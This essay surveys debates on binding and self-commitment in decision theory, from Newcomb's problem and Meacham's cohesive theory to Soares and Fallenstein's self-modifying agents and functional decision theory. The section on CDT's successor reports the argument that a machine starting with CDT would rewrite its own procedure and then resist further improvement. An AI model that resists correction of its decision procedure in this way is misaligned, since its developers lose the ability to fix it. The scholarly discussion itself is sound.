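An evidential decision theorist could have avoided the losing bets by binding herself beforehand to back the Yankees, which raises the question of whether this excuses her theory. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) considers a similar question using cases like that of Eve and Satan's apple, where a series of sensible choices ends in disaster.

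In another of their puzzles, Donald is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and he accepts for the same reason. God repeats the offer every evening, and Donald spends eternity in Hell. If he could bind himself to accept exactly a hundred offers, he would get two hundred days in Heaven for a hundred in Hell.

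Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that Donald's series of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, so a rule about the whole series would give them no motive in any particular decision, and that someone whose every choice is rational can't be faulted. They conclude that rational people who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

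*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* shows why this conclusion is uncomfortable. Eve's desires have no obvious defect, but she behaves much like someone with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could make such a person pay for one exchange after another until she has the same item she started with.

Meacham generalizes the argument into what he calls the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He then shows that this principle unexpectedly affects the dispute about wealth.

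The option to bind oneself in advance excuses EDT for the baseball bets and for the transparent boxes, where an evidential decision theorist could have bound herself to take one box before she looked. It doesn't excuse CDT in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. Nothing she does can influence that prediction, so CDT gives her no reason to bind herself to one box, even if she can. If she follows CDT, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. EDT still recommends taking one box, because doing so is evidence that the predictor predicted it.

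The table shows what each agent can expect if a nearly perfect predictor made its prediction about the boxes before she was born.

| Case | EDT, unable to bind | EDT, able to bind | CDT, with or without binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes transparent | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Ten baseball bets | −$7 | +$7 | +$7 |

If we compare only agents who can bind themselves, evidential decision theorists never do worse than causal ones in these cases and sometimes end up much richer. A principle that Arntzenius and colleagues used to defend ordinary causal decision theory therefore strengthens the best-known argument for evidential decision theory.

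A causal decision theorist might try to show that evidential decision theorists do no better by imagining one who has always known what the opaque box contains. This evidential decision theorist would take both boxes, however well she could bind herself, and would probably get only $1,000. Meacham thinks this case differs from the one in the original argument, where an agent expects one-boxers to be richer and still takes both boxes. An agent who has always known that her opaque box is empty never expects to gain by taking it alone.

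### Must a theory recommend itself?

In 1982, Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory for a series of problems is itself a decision problem. We can therefore apply a theory to the question of whether to adopt it. A theory recommends itself if it ranks its followers' behaviour best or tied for best.

Meacham restricts the test to agents who expect to keep learning sensibly, keep the same values and follow the theory. Without these limits, a theory could fail the test even though its recommendations were right. For example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but knows that she will drink if she goes. Her best strategy would be to go and not drink, but she wouldn't keep to it, so EDT rightly recommends staying at home.

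Even with the restrictions, both theories sometimes fail. Before an evidential decision theorist sees the transparent boxes, EDT favours taking one box whatever she sees, but once she sees them she will take both. Before Satan makes his first offer, CDT favours taking a hundred pieces and then stopping, but a follower of CDT will take them all. CDT also fails in Newcomb's problem if the agent knows of the problem before the prediction. As the calculation above shows, CDT then ranks being a one-boxer $979,000 higher than being a two-boxer.

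Meacham argues that if agents can bind themselves, both theories pass the test, because an agent can commit to the strategy her theory ranks best. The Binding Principle would then excuse the failures of agents who can't bind themselves.

It would also excuse a strange result of CDT in a story that Gibbard and Harper told about a man trying to avoid Death. Weeks ago, Death predicted whether the man would be in Damascus or Aleppo on a certain day, and wrote the predicted city in his appointment book. Whichever city the man decides on, he then has reason to think that Death is waiting there and that he should go to the other.

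In a later version by Reed Richter, the man is in the desert halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each. Jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, which is five hours away. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns round. Under CDT, he goes back and forth for four hours and then hurries to the nearer city. He can foresee all this, and he would rather have spent the time in a tavern. If he could bind himself to walk to one of the cities, he would arrive within an hour.

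### Meacham's case against the principle

Meacham thinks we should reject the Binding Principle, even though it would excuse results like Eve's. If a critic complains that CDT leads Eve to disaster, a defender who relies on the principle will answer that she would be fine if she could bind herself. But that would be a different situation, in which she has more options, and doing well there doesn't make the result in her actual situation any more acceptable.

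He compares this defence with one that some philosophers have offered for CDT in the Damascus story. If the man could choose his city by tossing a coin whose result Death can't predict, he would survive half the time and his decision would no longer be unstable. But the man has no such coin. Having one would put him in a much better position, as would knowing everything, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice because an omniscient person wouldn't need it.

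Schwarz has more sympathy for both defences. He has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomize, and he is inclined to say the same about binding. If he is right, an agent who can't bind herself falls short of the ideal that decision theory describes. We would still want to know what such an agent should do, since people often can't bind themselves.

Meacham accepts a weaker principle. If every theory led Eve to disaster unless she could bind herself, it would be unfair to blame CDT in particular. But he shows that a theory can avoid the disaster, by constructing one that requires an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. He calls it "cohesive" decision theory. It ranks complete strategies, which specify an act for every decision an agent might face, by the formula

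CoEU(S) = Σ P₀(w, given S) × U₀(w)

Here S is a strategy, w ranges over the ways the world might be, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and values. The probability can be causal or evidential. The theory then recommends whatever the best strategy prescribes in the agent's present situation. It permits Eve to stop after some number of pieces, even if she never planned to and has no unusual willpower.

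The agent can still use what she has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. But she judges the strategies from her initial point of view, which Meacham has to define. He finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs a person happened to have. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence, though these are hard to specify.

The theory also makes some odd recommendations. Its evidential version recommends taking one box in the transparent case even if you can see that the box is empty, and leaving with nothing. The theory also recommends that the alcoholic go to the bar, because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even though she expects to drink. Meacham acknowledges these drawbacks and claims only that standard decision theory also has real drawbacks, which the Binding Principle can't remove.

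Greene's proposal is similar. He rejects the assumption, common to CDT and EDT, that an agent should choose what is best from the standpoint of the present. Under his "inceptive maximization", an agent follows the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. He argues that rational ways of deciding are those that reliably produce what the agent values, given her beliefs, and that choosing from the standpoint of the present makes predictable agents less successful than they could be.

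### Spohn's early decision

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that CDT itself recommends taking one box once we describe the causes correctly, so we don't need a new theory. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but he had come to feel that replying "the predictor rewards irrationality" sounded self-pitying.

His argument depends on distinguishing the act of taking one box from the decision to take it. Neither the act nor the prediction causes the other, so a common cause must explain the predictor's success. Eells, who argued from the agent's self-knowledge that even EDT favours taking both boxes, had placed this cause before the agent's decision.

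Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause of the act and the prediction, since the predictor can detect what the agent has decided. Deciding to take one box then makes the million more likely by ordinary causation, so CDT recommends deciding this way. At the boxes, the agent simply carries out her decision.

Spohn illustrates the difference with two stories in which smoking itself is harmless. In the first, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone with the desire may as well smoke, since abstaining won't change her genes. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer. Spohn concludes that a rational person in the second story won't have the desire and so won't smoke. This seems right for someone who can choose her desires. But if she has the desire anyway, abstaining doesn't protect her. A causal decision theorist will say that, likewise, taking one box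 doesn't help an agent once her decision has affected the prediction.

Spohn answers that a person who has really decided doesn't face the question again. He applies the same analysis to a version of the toxin puzzle with a $10,000 prize and a brain scanner that detects the intention to drink. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day. Being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so you drink the toxin without further thought. This is close to what Schwarz means by binding. Both describe an agent who does what she settled earlier when she faces the boxes, but Spohn counts her act as rational, while Schwarz says that she no longer decides anything.

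The argument works best when the agent knows about the problem in advance, because she can then decide before the predictor studies her. But in the usual story, she first hears of it when standing in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that a rational person was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He points out that people have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

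Spohn's argument has a serious weakness if the agent only discovers her commitment, because her deliberation then comes too late to cause the prediction. Taking one box is then evidence that she had the right commitment, which sounds like evidential decision theory (EDT). Spohn denies that he has adopted EDT. He counts this kind of evidence only when the decision is the common cause, and he still advises a person with the gene in the first story to smoke if she wants to. But he assumes that being rational is enough to commit someone to one box. A two-boxer can say that her own rationality committed her all along to taking both.

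*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes in favour of taking one box, but its model adds non-causal knowledge to a network of causal relations instead of adding the agent's decision.

### Newcomb's Revenge

If we can't count on having been committed to taking one box all along, we could commit ourselves now, in case we ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz attributes this advice to Spohn and rejects it. The advice would be good if a disposition to take one box made a difference only in Newcomb's problem, where it pays, but the disposition can make a difference in other situations too.

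Schwarz gives the example of "Newcomb's Revenge". You again see $1,000 in a transparent box and may take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A demon investigated what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It put $1 million in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and left it empty if you would take one. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since what the demon put in the opaque box doesn't depend on what people do in this problem. The table shows what each kind of person gets if the predictor and the demon are always right.

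| What you would do in Newcomb's problem | You get in Newcomb's problem | You get in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The disposition to take one box gains you $999,000 in the original problem and loses you $1,000,000 in the new one. If you expect to face one of them and don't know which, the disposition benefits you only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely. Schwarz sees no reason to think that either is more likely. You can't avoid the loss by resolving to take one box in the original problem and both in the new one, because the demon penalizes you for resolving to take one box in the original.

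Defenders of functional decision theory, among others, might object that the demon is unfair to one-boxers. Schwarz replies that the original predictor is just as unfair to two-boxers, because it too gives a million to people with one disposition and withholds it from people with the other. One could answer that the original predictor at least responds to what people will do in the problem they face. But this doesn't help someone who is choosing a disposition for the rest of her life, because a penalty for that disposition leaves her worse off whichever problem it comes from.

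The case also poses a difficulty for Greene's standard of success. He predicts that, given enough time and a varied enough environment, people will move towards ways of deciding that reliably get them what they value. Whether they would become one-boxers therefore depends on how often they meet someone like the predictor and how often they meet someone like the demon.

A reader of Schwarz's post argued that this comparison favours one-boxers. People often judge someone's character before deciding whether to give her power over them. She could then take advantage of them, but she does better overall if she is the sort of person who won't. These encounters resemble Newcomb's problem, and demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. If nine in ten encounters are like the original problem and one in ten is like Newcomb's Revenge, the payoffs in the table give a one-boxer an expected $900,100 per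 encounter and a two-boxer $101,000.

Schwarz answered that everyday cases may look like Newcomb's problem only because we assume people care about nothing except money or years in prison. People also care about their integrity, their reputation and the person they are dealing with, so they may have ordinary reasons to keep their word, even under CDT.

This may explain why many people are already trustworthy, but someone who cares only about money still has to decide whether to become trustworthy. The reader's reply gives her a reason to, provided that she lives among people who can judge character and reward honesty. But others may judge character to exploit it. A con artist, for example, might look for victims who feel obliged to return favours and honour agreements. If she often meets people like that, a reputation for keeping her word could lose her more money than it earns.

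## The copied agent: what a causal decision theorist would turn itself into

A person who becomes trustworthy can't be sure of meeting people who will reward her for it, but an agent that is about to be copied and then deal with its copy can be surer of its partner, because the copy will inherit any change the agent makes now. Soares and Fallenstein used this case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) to work out which decision procedure a follower of CDT would choose for itself. They had artificial agents in mind, since people can copy software exactly and a program might be able to rewrite its own code.

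### Before and after the copying

Their example has four stages:

1. At time 1, the agent can change its decision procedure.
2. At time 2, someone copies the agent.
3. At time 3, the agent and its copy can each change their decision procedures.
4. At time 4, they play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Each player cares only about its own payoff. If the agent never changes, both players follow CDT at time 4, defect and get 1 each. If it turns itself into a cooperator at time 1, the copy will be a cooperator too, and each gets 2. The change is an ordinary cause of the copy's cooperation, so CDT recommends that the agent make the change and stop following CDT.

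Now suppose the agent misses this opportunity. At time 3 the copy already exists, so the agent can't affect the copy by changing itself. Becoming a cooperator would lower the agent's payoff by 1, whatever the chance that the copy cooperates, so under CDT the agent declines to change. The copy declines for the same reason, and each gets a payoff of 1.

The model of carry-over gives the same result. With these payoffs, a cooperative disposition benefits the agent if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than one half. The change raises the copy's chance from 0 to 1 if made at time 1 but has no effect on the copy if made at time 3, even though the opponent, the payoffs and the agent's preferences are the same at both times.

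The change at time 1 doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose each player keeps the new procedure with probability s and otherwise goes back to defecting. Each player's own cooperation then lowers its expected payoff by s, and the other's raises it by 2s, so each expects 1 + s. For any s above zero, this is more than the 1 each gets when both defect.

However, the agent has to change more than its plan for time 4. Both players can modify themselves again at time 3, and a player that still used CDT to decide about modifications would switch back to defecting, like MacIntosh's constrained maximizer who can switch off her disposition. The new procedure must therefore govern later modifications too. It should also be selective about partners, as FairBot is.

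The example also assumes that the players can't tell which of them is the original. If they could, an agent that cared only about the original would arrange at time 1 for the copy to cooperate and the original to defect, and would get 3. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) assumes that agents can commit their later selves to a decision, except for selfish copies, because each wants the gains for itself. Soares and Fallenstein's agent can still commit its copy because it rewrites the code that both run.

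### The successor of CDT

An agent could prepare separately for each problem of this kind, but it would be simpler to make one general change. Soares and Fallenstein work out what that change would be. At time t, a follower of CDT would turn itself into an agent that always does what it would have been best, by CDT's standard at time t, to bind itself to do. This decision procedure is the successor of CDT. In the notation used earlier for CDT, it ranks policies by

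EUₜ(π) = Σ Pₜ(π > S) × U(π and S)

Here π is a policy, and Pₜ(π > S) is the probability, given the agent's beliefs at time t, that S would hold if the agent adopted π then. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and later does whatever that policy prescribes for its situation. It can still use new evidence, since a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory has a similar formula, but it requires the agent to judge strategies by the beliefs it should have had before it had any evidence. The successor uses the beliefs the agent actually has when it modifies itself. This avoids having to specify ideal starting beliefs, but it makes the date of the modification very important.

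If someone copies or studies the agent after time t, the policy it adopts at t helps cause what the copy does or what the predictor expects. The successor therefore cooperates with the copy and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If the copying or studying happened before t, no policy adopted at t can affect the result, so the successor defects and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

Soares and Fallenstein explain the difference with what they call an "optimization target", which combines an agent's preferences with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent keeps the same preferences from time 1 to time 3, but at each moment it considers only what it can still influence, so its target shifts. The successor holds the target fixed at time t.

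### Retro blackmail

Doing badly in problems that began before it changed can still harm an agent, because anyone who has a copy of its original code can put it in such a problem at any time.

In a simpler case, an artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who never lies has its code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has written a virus that, once released, will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He avoids risks, so he will release the virus only if he is sure that the agent will pay.

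Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher releases the virus because he foresees this, and he would not release it if the agent were going to refuse. By CDT's own standard, an agent that expects such a threat and can change itself before anyone gets its code should therefore make itself refuse to pay.

Retro blackmail differs only in the order of events:

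1. The researcher gets the agent's original code.
2. The agent learns of his plan and can install a patch that makes it refuse to pay.
3. The researcher uses the original code to predict whether the agent will install the patch and whether it will pay.
4. He releases the virus only if he expects to be paid.

His prediction depends on what a simulated agent, running the original code, does about the patch. The table shows the real agent's losses.

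| | The simulated agent installs the patch | The simulated agent declines it |
|---|---|---|
| The real agent installs the patch | $0 | $150 million |
| The real agent declines it | $0 | $100 million |

If the simulated agent installs the patch, the researcher expects a refusal and never releases the virus, so the real agent loses nothing either way. If the simulated agent declines, he releases the virus, and the real agent is better off if it can still pay. Declining is never worse and may save $50 million. The real agent can't influence the simulated one, so CDT recommends declining.

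The agent would even pay to avoid the patch. If it assigns probability q to the simulated agent declining, avoiding the patch is worth q × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that q could be 1, in which case the agent would pay as much as $49 million to keep the patch away. It would then lose $149 million, including the ransom, instead of the $150 million it would expect to lose with the patch installed.

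They object that the simulated agent runs the same code in the same situation as the original, so both will make the same decision. Only two of the four cells can then occur, a loss of nothing if both install the patch and a loss of $100 million if both decline. This is the psychological twin dilemma again, with installing the patch in place of cooperating. A CDT agent can't escape the dilemma by modifying itself, because it faces the same dilemma when deciding whether to do so.

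If the researcher could also inspect the agent's current code, installing the patch would causally influence him, and CDT would recommend it. The example works only if he relies on the old code alone.

EDT has a similar weakness. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict whether the agent would pay him $100 million if asked. He sends a letter that explains the arrangement and asks for the money, but only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An EDT agent that gets the letter pays, because paying is then evidence that there is no scandal. On average, this policy costs it $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses. Before any letter arrives, EDT therefore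 also recommends becoming an agent that refuses.

### What a common ancestor would want

Armstrong describes the conflict between the two times without computers or blackmail. He imagines a mystical "brand X" that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. If you won't be able to interact with the other bearers, then by CDT's standard you shouldn't take the brand, because you would have to make sacrifices for them and your choice wouldn't cause anyone to cooperate. Gauthier's transparent agents do have a reason to take such a brand, since others can see it and respond to it.

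However, if you and the others have a common ancestor, that ancestor would want all of you to take the brand, along with any other brand that forces its bearers to cooperate. By arranging this in advance, the ancestor would cause each descendant to benefit from the others' cooperation. A descendant would refuse the brand if it decided alone after the others already existed.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives an example with larger numbers, based on a game by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players each choose in secret whether to give $2 to every other player or take $5 for themselves. Everyone gets $38 if they all give and $5 if they all take, but each player is $5 better off taking, whatever the others do. Suppose a powerful being tells you that it will make 19 copies of you tonight, and that tomorrow you will all play for a thousand times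 these amounts. It also leaves you a book on self-hypnosis. Under CDT, you should use the book tonight to make yourself a giver, which raises your payoff from $5,000 to $38,000. CDT gives you no reason to use it if you wait until morning.

Natural selection can fill the ancestor's role without anyone planning ahead. Oesterheld imagines a planet where agents regularly play such games with near-copies of themselves, and those with higher payoffs leave more copies. Agents who cooperate with their near-copies would become more common than followers of CDT, who always defect, even though none of the agents had a reason, under CDT, to adopt that disposition.

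Some agents never had an ancestor who could commit them. Armstrong considers them using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty falls asleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Each time, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she wants to make as much money as possible for a cause. If her later selves buy at a price of x, the average gain is

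½ × 2 × (1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

On Sunday, Beauty therefore wants them to buy at any price below two thirds of a pound, and she can commit them to doing so. In another version, Beauty doesn't exist on Sunday, and someone creates one or two people in identical rooms after the toss. Armstrong argues that these people should follow the same rule, because how a decision problem arose shouldn't affect what one does in it.

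A causal decision theorist can use this principle against him. If the history of a problem is irrelevant, so are the wishes of an ancestor who never acted on them. A player at time 3 whose ancestor could have made it a cooperator, but didn't, is then in the same position as one that never had an ancestor.

Armstrong also suggests how agents might cooperate without a brand. Suppose two players both believe that they will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Each then expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate and their belief turns out to be true. If both believe they will make opposite choices, each expects 0 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so both defect and their belief turns out to be false. Armstrong calls the first kind of belief a "self-confirming linking", and under his theory an agent adopts one with anyone who would do the same. But he notes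 that CDT's assumption that the other player decides independently can also be self-confirming. Two players who start with it will both defect, and neither can change the other's belief by changing its own.

### Agents too far away to influence

Oesterheld is mainly interested in agents who could never meet. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but whom we can't affect. He argues that when our decisions correlate with theirs, we should help them achieve their aims if we can do so with little sacrifice of our own, because this makes it more likely that they will help us with ours.

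Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little left to reduce where you live. You can produce 1 unit of value by your own standard or 100 units by the standard of agents who care about other things, such as art. Far away, someone who cares only about art can produce 1 unit by their own standard or 100 by yours. You each get 1 if you both pursue your own aims and 100 if you both help each other. Since neither of you can influence the other, CDT recommends taking the 1.

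A follower of CDT can't overcome this by modifying itself, because the distant agent isn't its descendant and won't be made from its code. Oesterheld therefore accepts that the self-modification argument doesn't support cooperation across a large universe. Supporting that cooperation requires rejecting CDT, or at least giving some weight to theories that account for such correlations.

He sees one exception. On Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum physics, the universe splits into branches, so the future contains huge numbers of near-copies of anyone alive now. These near-copies all descend from the present agent, so she can influence them by committing today. A causal decision theorist who accepts this interpretation has a reason to commit to cooperating with them. But the commitment doesn't cover agents whose history separated from hers before she made it.

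The date of a prediction matters in the same way. Oesterheld discusses counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, you get $10,000, provided the predictor expects you would have paid after tails. If the predictor will study you after you commit, then before the toss, committing to pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950. If it based its prediction on what you were like last year, CDT gives you no reason to commit.

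Oesterheld thinks correlated reasoning matters little between people on Earth. They rarely know that they reason alike, and they usually meet repeatedly, so each can influence how the other behaves. So in most human dealings, the successor's limits matter less than whether people can read one another's dispositions.

### A theory that doesn't need replacing

Soares and Fallenstein consider the suggestion that programmers needn't settle these questions because an intelligent machine could correct its own decision theory. They reply that a machine starting with CDT would adopt the successor and then resist further improvement. It would still pay the retro-blackmailer. They conclude that CDT doesn't correctly identify the best available action, either directly or through the successor it recommends.

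*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed an alternative intended to make such replacements unnecessary. Under this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Someone who sees a calculator add two numbers can infer what a working calculator on the other side of the world will show for the same sum. Likewise, an agent that considers cooperating with its twin supposes that the twin cooperates too, since both compute the same function. The agent doesn't have to bind itself beforehand, because it acts on the best disposition whenever a problem comes up.

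The table compares the theories when opponents copy or predict perfectly. "The change" is the adoption of the successor of CDT.

| Problem | CDT, unchanged | Successor of CDT | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma with a copy from after the change | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dilemma with a copy from before the change | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blackmailer has code from after the change | −$100 million | $0 | $0 |
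| Blackmailer has code from before the change | −$100 million | −$100 million | $0 |

Yudkowsky and Soares also use binding to answer causal decision theorists, who often compare taking one box to refusing to smoke when a lesion causes both cancer and the love of smoking, a case similar to Spohn's story of the gene. They imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments, one to take one box and the other not to smoke. She will eagerly accept the first if it takes effect before the prediction, but she will turn down the second because it can't protect her from cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to a decision.

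A causal decision theorist can agree that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion, because an early commitment changes the disposition the predictor responds to, but no commitment can remove a lesion. This difference doesn't show that taking one box after the prediction, without having committed to it, affects how much money is in the boxes. It supports binding oneself in advance, which CDT already recommends.

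Burgess would say that a theory isn't defective just because it recommends its own replacement, since he sees no inconsistency in committing oneself to one box beforehand and taking both afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosopher James Joyce, like Lewis, thinks that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that it isn't a rational agent's fault if someone punishes her for her disposition. On this view, CDT doesn't contradict itself in the copy example. Changing at time 1 and changing at time 3 are different acts with different effects, so it can be rational to do one and not the other.

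Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who take both boxes do worse in Newcomb's problem, whatever their reasoning. They admit that a predictor could unfairly reward people for following a silly rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. But that predictor would be rewarding a procedure, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it expects, so anyone can win the million by predictably taking one box.

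This leaves Soares and Fallenstein's complaint that the successor is itself defective. By CDT's standard it is not, because no other procedure has better expected effects at time t. The successor's losses to the retro-blackmailer count against it only if the agent could have affected what the simulated agent did, and CDT denies that it could. Someone who already thinks that twins should cooperate will find the complaint convincing, but a committed causal decision theorist need not.

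The two sides agree more about how to build an agent. Before the code exists, its programmer, like Armstrong's common ancestor, can influence every later copy and simulation. A programmer who follows CDT would therefore build an agent that cooperates with its copies and refuses blackmail. Even if the retro-blackmailer then stole the original code, the agent would still refuse to pay. Oesterheld makes the same point about AI, arguing that a causal decision theorist would program it to take some of these correlations into account.

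### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that the theory gives terrible advice to someone who is already in trouble. Suppose you did something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it.

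How often the theory gives this advice depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin would cost you $1,000,000, and he threatens only people he expects to pay. If he is wrong about a fraction e of people, those who pay lose an average of (1 − e) × $1, and those who refuse lose e × $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy, and the theory recommends it, only if he makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. In the virus case, refusing risks $150 million to save $100 million, so it is the better policy if the researcher is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. Requiring such an accurate blackmailer makes the $1 case rarer, but a person in it who follows the theory is still ruined. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

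Schwarz also questions the claim that functional decision theorists do better. Among people who are already being blackmailed, followers of CDT do much better because they pay the dollar. Over whole lives, functional decision theorists may do better because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to count this benefit when it results from an agent's own disposition, but functional decision theorists also count what would have happened if other people's decisions had been different.

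To show this, he imagines a man deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore tells him to have the child. Causal decision theorists in his position remain childless and are much happier. The man's disposition can't have caused his birth, so by the self-modification argument he has no reason to adopt functional decision theory.

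Schwarz instead proposes that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. Suppose the agent values its copy's payoff as much as its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the copy cooperates, cooperating is then worth 4 and defecting 3. If the copy defects, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2. Cooperation therefore dominates, even for an agent that follows CDT. Similarly, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in can rationally refuse a blackmailer. This is like MacIntosh's proposal that constrained maximizers change their preferences, except that an engineer can choose the preferences before the agent exists.

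If a retro-blackmailer has the original code of an agent that already exists, CDT again gives the agent no reason to give itself pride, because doing so now won't influence him. The agent's concern for others also has to be selective, or it will be as easy to exploit as someone with Sen's other-regarding preferences. Schwarz admits that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

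Schwarz's most technical objection concerns how functional decision theorists evaluate their options. They have to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it doesn't give, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement. If the function recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares need a way to draw only the relevant conclusions, and Schwarz complains that they don't provide one. Soares and Fallenstein had already conceded that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of such suppositions. Schwarz suggests that an agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, which could at least be true.

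### Treating it as a theory of commitment

The dispute may be partly about what a decision theory is for. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied suggests that functional decision theory and related theories, many of them developed on the forum LessWrong, are better understood as theories of how to commit oneself. Decision theory would then be about which acts are rational, and commitment theory about how to make our later selves act irrationally when this benefits us. In Parfit's terms, those later acts would be cases of rational irrationality.

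Schmied proposes that everyone now make a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. A person who had made it would pay the driver who rescued her from the desert, even if she agreed with Parfit that paying was irrational. She would act as a functional decision theorist does, without having to claim that her choice affects the past.

Schmied tests the idea on a case based on one by William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must choose between two transparent boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, and the left-hand box holds a real bomb that will burn him to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the real bomb there only if it expected him to choose the right-hand box. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. If he had committed earlier to choosing the left-hand box, he would almost certainly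 have found it empty and avoided the cleaning. The great commitment may therefore require him to choose the left-hand box even though he can see the bomb in it. Schmied finds it easier to imagine someone dying out of loyalty to a past commitment than to accept that choosing the bomb is rational.

It is doubtful whether people can make such a commitment. Schmied compares it to telling yourself at night to get up early, but in that case you usually still have a reason to get up when morning comes. Someone who considers the later act irrational in advance may be unable to intend it, just as Kavka's subject is unable to intend to drink the toxin. Schmied accepts that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment when their life was at stake.

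He describes the great commitment as good by definition, but a causal decision theorist would limit it to copies and predictions made after the commitment, because it can't influence earlier ones. CDT therefore recommends committing to the successor rather than to all of functional decision theory. Schmied replies that the difference hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail to tell the two commitments apart. This is plausible for people but less so for software, because others may have kept its original code.

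When other people are making commitments too, "whatever it would have been good to commit oneself to" can be hard to determine, even with a date. A reader of Schmied's essay on LessWrong wondered whether he had just committed himself to claiming $9 whenever he divided $10 in an ultimatum game. He would gain if the other player accepted whatever was left. But if she had committed herself to refusing anything below $5, both would get nothing. As with Gauthier's constrained maximizers, the best disposition depends on which dispositions others adopt.

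Another commenter, whom Schmied calls Wei, objected to giving up the word "rational". Wei would rather look for an account on which people should always do what is rational than accept that they should make their future selves irrational. Schmied answered that his proposal was mainly a way to start a conversation with sceptics, and that one could also describe decision and commitment as two sides of rationality. He doesn't regard the proposal as the final account. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces his series of essays on the subject, argues that the full theory requires metaphysical claims and that those claims are true.
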